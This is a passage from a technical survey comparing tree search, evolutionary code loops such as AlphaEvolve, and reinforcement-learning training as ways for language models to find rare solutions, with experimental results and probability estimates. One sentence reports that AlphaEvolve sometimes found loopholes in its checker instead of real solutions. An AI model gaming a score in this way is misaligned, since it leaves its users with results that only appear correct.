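Best-of-8 had the highest average accuracy, but its lead over beam search and Monte Carlo tree search was not statistically significant. Beam search generated about two and a half times as much text as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search eleven times as much. Keeping a single path and choosing among six candidates at each step used about a third less compute than best-of-8 and was one point less accurate. Best-first search, which always extends the partial answer with the highest score, reached a finished answer only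 53% of the time.

Monte Carlo tree search had more mixed results than its average suggests. It had the best result of any method on six of the 23 sets, but on the science questions from the MMLU test it scored 32%, compared with 74% for best-of-8. Without that set, its average would be 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8, which is still a small gain for generating eleven times as much text.

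AIME, the hardest contest in the collection, is the most relevant to rare solutions. Monte Carlo tree search answered seven of the 30 problems from 2025 correctly, while eight plain samples per problem included a correct answer for six. On the 30 problems from 2024, tree search solved eight, plain sampling seven, and one version of beam search nine. Search therefore sometimes found and chose correct answers that did not appear in eight samples. But the differences are only one or two problems, and if Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as much text here too, the same amount of text would have allowed nearly 90 plain samples per problem.

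Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the scorer. The correlation between its score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem sets unlike the two used to train the scorer. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search avoids the least reliable scores by running every path to the end and scoring only finished answers. The researchers think this is why it ranked best among the tree searches.

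### How scoring errors add up

A scorer that is right most of the time can still make the search miss a long solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the candidates always include a valid step, and the scorer keeps a valid one 95% of the time. The search then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For a solution with 30 steps, the most that Yu and colleagues allowed on MATH, this falls to 21%.

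If the scorer makes the same mistake every time it sees a problem, a bigger budget doesn't help the search, which in this example would stay at 60% however long it ran. Plain sampling with a 5% chance of success per sample succeeds 81% of the time with 32 samples, and it overtakes the search at 18. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern, with search ahead at small budgets and behind at larger ones.

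When solutions are rare, even a flawed scorer can make tree search far better than sampling. Suppose the one-shot probability is 1 in 10,000. If the scorer kept a valid step 95% of the time, the search would have a 60% chance of success, which plain sampling needs about 9,100 samples to match. If the scorer kept a valid step only half the time, the search would succeed about once in 1,000 runs. A run with eight candidates per step generates as much text as eight samples, which would succeed about once in 1,250 tries, so the search would be hardly better than sampling. Whether tree search finds rare solutions thus depends on how fast the scorer gets worse as solutions get rarer, and evidence from both experiments indicates that it does get worse on harder and less familiar problems.

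Rohatgi and colleagues study the same problem for methods that try to match a target distribution. In one of their examples, the scorer slightly overrates one of two equally good kinds of step. The gap between the search's output and the target then grows at least in proportion to the scoring error times the square root of the number of steps, until it reaches a constant size. An error that is harmless in a ten-step answer can therefore badly distort a thousand-step one.

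In their other example, the scorer is one step late. The proposer writes a string of digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, while in the target distribution each digit is 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each partial string the correct score for that string without its last digit. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two. But when the search chooses the next digit, both options have the same score, because a digit doesn't affect the score until another digit follows it. The search therefore picks 1 half the time, as it would without a scorer.

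### Backtracking with an imperfect scorer

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a search algorithm that can undo earlier steps. It takes a random walk through the tree of partial answers. Half the time it stays where it is, which the mathematical proof requires. Otherwise it moves either to a longer partial answer or back to the previous one. Each forward move is weighted by the proposer's probability for that step times the score of the resulting text. The backward move is weighted by the score of the current text.

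In the late-scorer example, this rule uses the delayed information, so the walk tends to undo bad digits and keep good ones. Suppose the walk is partway through a string and has just added a 0. The scores of the possible continuations already reflect that poor choice, but the score of the current text doesn't yet. When the walk moves, it goes back about 65% of the time, compared with about 41% after a 1.

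If the score of every finished answer is exact, and every intermediate score is right to within a constant factor, the finished answers that VGB returns follow the target distribution as closely as desired. Errors in the intermediate scores slow the walk but don't distort its results. The bound on the number of moves per walk grows roughly with the square of the answer's length and the fourth power of the error factor, so scores off by a factor of two multiply it by 16, and scores off by a factor of ten multiply it by 10,000. The walk often stops at an unfinished answer and has to restart, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length. A modified version needs only about the square, which for a 100-step answer is on the order of 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for a search that never goes back.

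Backtracking doesn't make a hard step easier to find. When the proposer has too many possible next steps to list, the computation needed for each move still grows with the action-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of a single step.

The guarantee also depends on where the scorer is accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for scorers that are accurate on average over the target distribution, which consists of answers worth finding. They also show that no efficient algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee if the scorer is only known to be accurate on average over the proposer's own output. A scorer trained on that output can do well on average and still misjudge every beginning of a rare correct answer.

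Azarmehr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of score, the expected number of further steps to a solution. If the errors in the score are random and independent, averaging several evaluations of the same partial answer keeps the search reasonably fast. If the errors are small in percentage terms but consistently misleading, the search is not guaranteed to stay fast. In one of their examples, a solution is a chain of steps that each succeed half the time. For a chain of 100 steps, the expected number of tries falls from 200 at the start to 198 after the first success, a 1% difference that a scorer with a 10% error can easily hide.

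The experiments with VGB cover small tasks, and most of them measure how closely its output matches the target distribution.

- On strings of three letters, where one letter is forbidden, VGB came closer to the target than choosing step by step with the same trained scorer. Its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- In a task built around delayed information, it found correct answers in less time than choosing step by step, and the difference grew with length.
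- On nested brackets, a small model had to complete beginnings of a kind that was rare in its training data. With about the same number of calls to the proposer, no competing setting was both more accurate and more varied. In a second test, VGB needed fewer calls than sampling whole answers.
- A language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function. The lengths of the correct test cases were closer to the target with VGB, but the share of distinct ones was almost the same, at 37.4% compared with 37.0%.

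Rohatgi and colleagues say that the improvements mostly require more computation. The bracket task provides some evidence that backtracking helps with unusual problems. None of the tasks requires a long mathematical argument or a program that the proposer would almost never write.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker removes one of the two sources of error in these experiments, which is choosing a wrong answer over a correct one. It therefore also removes the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found for programs with weak tests. Yu and colleagues point out that in automated theorem proving, coverage equals the success rate, because one valid proof is enough. If their results carried over to proofs, search with a weak scorer would lose to sampling just as badly at large budgets.

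The checker also makes sampling harder for search to beat. In the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, the scorer's choice among eight samples was right 72.7% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right 79.8% of the time. With a perfect final check, best-of-8 would have gained about seven points without drawing more samples. Tree searches that finish many answers would gain as well, so a fair test would have to compare how often each method produces at least one right answer.

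A proof assistant such as Lean can check a finished proof exactly and reject an illegal step at once, but it doesn't measure whether a legal step brings the proof closer to completion. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and at each one the proposer generates an illegal step 50% of the time, a legal but useless step 40% of the time and the right step 10% of the time. A sampled proof is then correct once in 10 billion attempts on average. If the search redraws each illegal step until it gets a legal one, the chance of the right step doubles to 20%, and the chance of a complete proof rises about a thousandfold, to roughly 1 in 10 million. To improve further, the search must distinguish useful steps from useless ones, which again requires a scorer that can make mistakes.

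Some provers score partial proofs with fixed rules instead of a trained model. Yu and colleagues think such rules have limited effectiveness. They cite DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which combines feedback from a proof assistant with Monte Carlo tree search, as an example. VGB's strongest guarantee fits formal proofs well because it assumes exact scores for finished answers but tolerates errors in the scores of partial ones. However, Rohatgi and colleagues did not test VGB on proofs.

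### Search inside a single sample

The mathematics models in these experiments write short solutions, averaging about ten steps in the tests by Cinquin and colleagues. We can't tell from these experiments whether an outer search would help current reasoning models, which use more compute per sample and already backtrack within each one.

Two experiments with the Game of 24 compare an outer search with a search written out as text. *Algorithm of Thoughts* prompts the model to explore and abandon possibilities within its answer. This method solved 78% of the problems, slightly more than Tree of Thoughts, after people corrected by hand the answers in which the model had found a solution but failed to recognise it or state it properly.

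*TSLM* reports a larger difference for Llama-3-8B. After training on complete records of searches, including the dead ends, the model solved 47% of the problems with a single long answer. Tree of Thoughts, using a model trained only on correct solutions, solved 32% with up to 100 finished answers. Another model, which learned to mark the branches of the search explicitly, solved all of them. The two models trained to search saw far more information about the game during training than the one used for Tree of Thoughts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching inside the text.

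The advantage also seems to depend on the task. On GSM8K, training on search records made almost no difference. The model scored 55.9% with a single answer, compared with 55.8% when trained on correct solutions alone. Tree of Thoughts scored 62.3% with its hundred answers. A program can list every move in the Game of 24 and record every dead end. GSM8K's word problems have no such list, so the researchers had to build their training examples from a model's own attempts.

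## Does feeding earlier results back into the prompt reach further?

Tree search often misses rare solutions because its scorer misjudges unfinished answers. An evolutionary loop scores only finished answers, usually computer programs, and for many tasks it can measure exactly how good they are. The loop also adds earlier solutions to the prompt. A model that would almost never produce a particular solution from the problem alone may be likely to produce it when shown a similar one that nearly works.

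Suppose the model solves a problem once in a million samples, but one sample in 100 is a near miss, and the model turns a near miss into a solution once in 100 tries when it sees one in the prompt. If the score identifies near misses, a loop that feeds them back needs about 200 samples on average. Best-of-N with 200 samples succeeds at most once in 5,000 runs. If near misses score the same as other failures, the loop can still show the model each failure and ask for one revision. About one in 10,000 pairs of sample and revision succeeds, so this takes about 20,000 samples on average.

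Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in one sample. This limit assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't apply to a loop that feeds results back into the prompt. By a similar argument, the chance that a loop outputs an answer is at most the expected sum, over all its samples, of the answer's probability given the prompt used for that sample. A loop can therefore exceed the N-fold limit only if its later prompts make the answer more likely. They can also make it less likely, for example if the earlier programs all share a wrong approach and the model keeps refining it.

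### Single-step and cumulative selection

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a simple program to show how small improvements can add up to a result that chance would almost never produce in one step. The target is METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* with 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space. In single-step selection, the program generates 28 random characters and starts over after every failure. There are 27^28 possible lines, so success takes about 10^40 tries on average. In cumulative selection, the program copies its current line repeatedly with random errors and continues from the copy closest to the target.

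A simplified version shows why this is so much faster. The program replaces the character at one random position with a random character and undoes the change if it makes the line worse. If m characters are still wrong, each try has an m/756 chance of correcting one, because there are 28 positions and 27 possible characters. A random line starts with about 27 wrong characters, so the whole line takes about 756 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/27), or 2,900, tries. As in step-by-step search with a perfect scorer, the waiting times for the separate characters add up instead of multiplying.

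This works only because the score rewards partial progress. If the score showed only whether the whole line was right, all wrong lines would score the same, and the search would again take about 10^40 tries. If it counted only complete words, the program would have to get all eight letters of METHINKS right by chance, which happens about once in 282 billion tries. The coarser the score, the larger the improvement the program has to find in a single step. Dawkins's program computes its score by comparing each line with the answer. A search for an unknown solution needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to the solution but can be computed without knowing the solution.

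Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary loop, to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of score mattered a great deal. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the cylinders that touch, since it also rewards moving two cylinders closer together before they touch. In their experience, AlphaEvolve works best when the score is smooth enough to improve gradually, and it sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

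A loop also exploits any error in the score. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions, for example when the checker tested a condition only at selected points instead of everywhere. Random errors are also a problem, because a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose score was raised by chance.

### Programs that run their own search

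Loops of this kind usually have the model write a program, even when the solution is a mathematical object. In one of AlphaEvolve's standard problems, the task is to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution consists of 52 coordinates and 26 radii. If a language model could get each coordinate right to two digits but had to guess the next three at random, it would get all 52 right about once in 10^156 samples.

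The same model can easily write a program that starts from a rough arrangement and calls a standard numerical optimiser, which finds the remaining digits in seconds. Georgiev and colleagues call this "search mode". Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is scored on that object. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The program may also start from the best object found so far, so the loop passes on objects as well as code. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results this way than by asking for the objects directly.

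Search mode doesn't break the N-fold limit, which applies to the texts the model samples, in this case programs. Many different programs can lead to the same arrangement of circles, so a single sample may have a considerable chance of leading to it even though the model would never write down the coordinates itself. Best-of-N benefits from sampling programs as much as an evolutionary loop does, so a record-breaking list of coordinates is no evidence that the loop was necessary.

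Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to search among programs. Many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the countless mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck often don't. A model that tends to write short, natural programs is therefore less likely to get stuck on the mediocre ones.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early loop of this kind. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it was the first to show that functions written by a language model can help discover provably correct new knowledge about an open scientific problem. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line, and better methods for packing items into bins.

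In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare the system with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, used millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and gets better as the language model improves.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be very simple. The system then repeats the following steps:

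1. It picks a parent program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. The system applies the changes, runs the new program and stores it with its score.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. In the 2025 experiments, a fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) made most of the proposals, and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) occasionally added better ones.

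AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of comparable generality, from 1969, takes 49. Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by the share of random starting points from which it reached that number. The loop could therefore improve the second measure while the first stayed the same. Fifteen successive changes turned the initial program into the successful one.

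Those 15 changes are consistent with cumulative selection, but we can't tell from them how rare the final program was. The model might have written an equally good program in a single attempt, by a different route. Testing this would require drawing as many independent samples from the same model as the search used and running them in the same way.

Georgiev and colleagues tested how the design of the loop affects its results, mostly on an autocorrelation inequality, a problem about the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. They ran AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 parallel threads, repeating the experiment 100 times with 2 threads and 10 times with 20. Runs with more threads beat the published record sooner but used more model calls in total. If the calls were independent, the total needed would hardly depend on how many ran at once. The extra calls suggest that a call is more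 useful when earlier results are available, though the data are noisy.

Model strength mattered less on this easy problem than on a harder one. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheapest way to beat the record was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, a harder problem about sets of points and lines, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding some calls to a weaker model sometimes gave better results than using the strong model alone, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas were more varied.

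### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such loops do better than simpler methods with the same budget. They spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, and one of its developers helped with the runs. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge.

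The first of the two simpler methods, *independent sampling*, is best-of-N with programs. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generates 20 programs, then another 20 from prompts that each include three programs from the previous round and their results. It picks the three at random from those that ran successfully, whatever their score. After ten rounds it starts over.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
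|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
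| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve all found the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost to it on five, while sequential conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost to it on three.

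Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the complexity of existing loops adds little. This conclusion doesn't extend to feedback itself, because sequential conditioned sampling also puts earlier programs into the prompt. It beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. These results slightly favour showing the model its earlier programs, but provide no evidence that selecting them carefully helps.

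The evidence is weak either way because the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, as running all three methods on one problem cost more than $70. In a separate test on circle packing with a similarly plain prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best value in only one of three runs, so it may have been lucky on that problem and unlucky on others. The researchers also had to adjust some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with the defaults.

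The kissing number is the main exception to the pattern of near ties. It is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had reached 592 before AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, but none of the three methods in the test got past 438. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve started from a simple or random arrangement, so it did not simply add a sphere to the 592 already known. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget than the three methods, and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

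Gideoni and colleagues expected this problem to suit repeated improvement, because models tend to write down the spheres' positions directly in their first answer instead of extending a known construction. But sequential conditioned sampling did no better than independent sampling. A loop might need many small improvements to get from 438 to 593, and $20 may have been too little to find them. If so, loops would have their largest advantage on this type of problem, and the experiment was too small to detect it.

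The researchers expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets. They cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) in which a very simple loop rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, with hundreds of dollars spent per experiment. This comparison is again between two loops, so it doesn't show how independent sampling would do on the same budget.

With few samples, a loop can do worse than independent sampling. On ten programming tasks from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of hard optimisation problems that need good approximate solutions, each method generated 50 programs. Independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that ShinkaEvolve works strictly in sequence, so a poor early program can make all the later ones worse.

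### Hints and better formulations

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, describes what good arrangements look like and names a suitable optimiser. ShinkaEvolve found its best value in all three runs with these hints and in one of three without them. This is weak evidence, since a split this favourable would occur by chance one time in five even if the hints had no effect. The same prompt made both simpler methods slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

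Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for Nikodym sets in two dimensions, where the goal is to include as few of the q² points as possible. At first, its sets left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a construction exists that leaves out about q^(3/2), without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about a million, while q log q is about 94,000. A one-sentence hint about what was possible led AlphaEvolve to a solution it hadn't found by working from its own results.

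Reformulating a problem can help more than any search. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. In AlphaEvolve's version, a program chooses the coefficients of the first four terms of a series. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison improved the earlier bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521, probably about the best possible with four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

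When every method reaches the same ceiling, the comparison gives little evidence about which one is better at finding rare solutions. The important step was the new formulation, which people supplied. None of the methods could have proposed it, because the scoring function accepted only four terms.

Information from outside the loop can also help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a loop that looks up published research before it proposes changes. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the reported score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 with the model's own knowledge and to 0.815 with the research step. Progress came in sudden jumps, unlike the steady gains of Dawkins's program. One would expect such jumps if most proposals change nothing important and a rare one brings in a better idea.

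A small model may need help with the search procedure itself. In *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored only 1.17 on circle packing when run in an open-source loop called OpenEvolve. The same model scored 2.64 when a second model, trained during the search, wrote its instructions and tools. The first model's network never changed, so it could already produce a good packing, but OpenEvolve's feedback alone didn't lead it to one.

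### Evidence that loops beat independent sampling

Machine-learning competitions show how feedback can make a rare success common. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours on each of ten Kaggle competitions. Programs that the model wrote from the description alone almost never ran, because the data contained details that the description left out. Even best-of-N would have had almost no working programs to choose from, so the researchers had to add a step to both simpler methods in which the model sees the error and tries again until the program works.

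Sequential conditioned sampling also scored higher than independent sampling on seven of the ten competitions. It matched or beat AIDE, a loop designed for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling did so on two. Although the paper found little use for elaborate loops, these results are good evidence that feedback helps.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback more directly by switching it off. CodeEvolve is an open-source loop that shows the model a parent program, that program's ancestors and a few other solutions as inspiration. In the version without evolution, the model received the initial prompt and program every time, and no later results. The researchers ran each version three times with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model.

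The full loop had better average results than the version without evolution and needed fewer evaluations. A third version, with a basic form of evolution, needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full loop to reach the same result with 26 circles. With 32 circles, only the full loop beat AlphaEvolve's packing, with a sum of radii of about 2.9396 compared with 2.9379.

This comparison may overstate the benefit of feedback. The version without evolution always edits the same initial program, which is often trivial, whereas independent sampling in the test by Gideoni and colleagues lets the model write a program from scratch. The comparison also counts only evaluations, which leaves out the extra compute needed to process a loop's longer prompts. However, each version had three runs, so the result depends less on a single lucky search.

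The results for 26 circles suggest how large the benefit might be. CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 after about 900 calls to the open model, for about $6. Independent sampling from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 2.632 for $20. But the prompts differed, and Gideoni and colleagues had earlier found that independent sampling could match the best known packing within 1,000 samples if the prompt included an exact function for computing the radii. On this problem, a good prompt may therefore have the same effect as feeding back earlier results.

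Assumpção and colleagues also disagree with Gideoni and colleagues about whether the details of a loop matter. With the same model and number of evaluations, CodeEvolve had a better average result than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems. For 26 circles, its average was 2.636, compared with 2.476 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.550 for OpenEvolve. Both findings could be true if a weaker model depends more on the design of the loop. Alternatively, CodeEvolve's developers may have known how to set up their own system better than the other two.

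*DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports a test of which part of the feedback is useful, using AlphaEvolve's method on problems from five fields. Removing the scores from the prompt hardly changed the results, as long as the prompt contained the best earlier programs. When it contained randomly chosen earlier programs instead, performance collapsed, even with the scores included. The model apparently learns from the good programs, and the scores are useful mainly for choosing them.

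That seems to conflict with the success of sequential conditioned sampling, which also chooses programs at random. But it chooses only from programs in the latest round that ran, and it used a strong model whose programs often did their own numerical search, so most of its examples may already have been fairly good. CodeEvolve's results fit both findings. It beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 32 circles when the prompt showed two or three other solutions without the parent's ancestors, but not when it showed the ancestors alone.

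*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims for loops at large budgets. Its system, SimpleTES, uses OpenAI's open gpt-oss models to run many lines of improvement in parallel, drawing several candidates at each step and keeping the best. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), SimpleTES chooses which earlier solutions to show the model with a variant of AlphaGo's PUCT rule. The rule gives a bonus to solutions it has rarely used and favours those whose descendants scored well, so a mediocre program can stay in use if it led to good ones.

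Ye and colleagues tested SimpleTES on 21 problems in six fields and report results better than the best known ones, including a version of LASSO, a widely used statistical method, that runs more than twice as fast, and a way of arranging quantum circuits that cuts the number of extra operations by 24.5%. SimpleTES consistently outperformed both stronger models and more complicated loops, so the loop must contribute a lot. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of running and scoring many programs. Separating them requires a comparison with an equal number of independent samples from the same model, like the best-of-25,600 baseline in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*.

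*Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods more evenly on the task of finding an equation to fit a dataset. It treated best-of-N, repeated refinement, tree search and evolution as different ways to use the same budget, and tested minimal versions of each to exclude the effects of prompts and other enhancements. The most important choice was the width of the search, meaning how much of the budget goes to parallel exploration instead of successive improvements. The best width generally increased with the budget, and the choice of method mattered less.

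## Does training on the results reach further than searching with a fixed model?

Training can make a rare solution common enough to appear in a single sample because it changes the network, while an evolutionary loop changes only the prompt. But the model usually trains on its own samples, so it has no example to learn from if it never samples the solution.

### How rewards change probabilities

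In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program draws answers from the model, an outcome checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the program adjusts the network to make the rewarded answers more probable. The GRPO method draws a group of answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage of

(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

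In theory, training could make almost any solution common. If training penalizes straying from the original model, the best possible result is the same tilted distribution as for search. But training has to sample a solution before it can make it common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model on 2,000 competition problems, drawing eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. Over 450 steps, that is about 230 answers per problem. If a problem's one-shot probability stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one correct answer among the 230 would be 2.3%.

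Training can make a solution more likely even if it never rewards that solution directly, because the same network answers all the problems. Practising a technique on easy problems may make the model more likely to produce a hard step in a difficult one. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Better with one sample, worse with hundreds

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematics, and also tested models on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the starting 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128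 samples than its trained version did. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points with one sample but fell behind as the number of samples grew.

The 2,000-problem experiment shows how this develops during training. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the training and test problems came from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Test problems, 1 sample | Test problems, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
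|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

A problem's pass@k always rises with p, the chance of solving it with one sample, so lower coverage at 256 samples suggests that p fell on some problems. Suppose training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 on nine problems and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.0001 on a tenth. The average success rate with one sample rises from 9% to 81%, but the expected share of problems solved within 256 samples falls from 99.9% to 90%.

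Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 selected programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

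Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models. In one test, the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same average probability per token as its own more typical answers. That test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a very unlikely step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 1 in a million changes their measure by only about 1.4%. The sampling results are better evidence, but they cover only solutions that appear within about a thousand samples, not rarer ones.

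The loss of coverage also depends on how long training lasts. In the main comparison by Yue and colleagues, all six training algorithms slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 samples, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. On the test problems in the table, three of the six were ahead by up to 0.6 points. These differences are too small to show that training expanded coverage, but they don't show a clear loss either. With GRPO, coverage of the test problems fell by five points only after 450 steps.

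Coverage declines partly because the trained model's output is less varied than the base model's. Raising the trained model's temperature until the two were equally varied improved its coverage slightly, but it remained below the base model's. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight also helped but did not close the gap.

Distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of samples tested. The training examples included solutions that the smaller model might almost never have sampled. A long search could also supply such examples. Once the model has been trained to produce these solutions often, the next search starts with a model that makes better proposals.

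### Evidence that training can increase coverage

Other groups have reported gains at large k. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, stayed ahead of its starting model up to k = 1,024 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Training on Guru, a dataset that covers six kinds of reasoning, also raised pass@k, particularly on complex tasks that are rare in pretraining data. This fits the idea that training adds most where the starting model has had little practice.

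*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, from 2025, offers a two-stage explanation. Early training raises the probability of successes the model already samples often, which can reduce coverage. Once those successes are near their maximum probability, further training can raise the probability of rarer and better alternatives when they are sampled, and coverage may grow. The figures of Yue and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this, because coverage was still falling when their training ended at 450 steps.

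The starting model alone doesn't explain the disagreement. AceReason-Nemotron began from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, but so did DeepCoder-14B, for which Yue and colleagues report the usual crossover on LiveCodeBench. The two models also differ in size and training, which could explain the disagreement.

Both sides could also be partly right, since a coverage curve shows only the balance of gains and losses. A better test would take problems outside the training set that the starting model fails in all 100,000 samples, and count how many the trained model solves within 100. Those failures would put p, the starting model's chance of success per sample, below about 3 in 100,000, so the trained model could solve such problems reliably within 100 samples only if training had raised p at least several hundredfold. The test should also count problems that the starting model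 solves within 100 samples but the trained model fails in all 100,000, and repeat both counts as training continues. The checker would have to be perfect, since even a tiny rate of false passes would ruin the result at this scale.

### What happens to rare correct answers

Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, offer an explanation for the loss of coverage. Probabilities have to add up to one, so when an update makes the sampled correct answers more probable, everything else becomes less probable. In their simplified model, an answer y that the update didn't sample ends up with a probability of

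P(y) / (1 + α),

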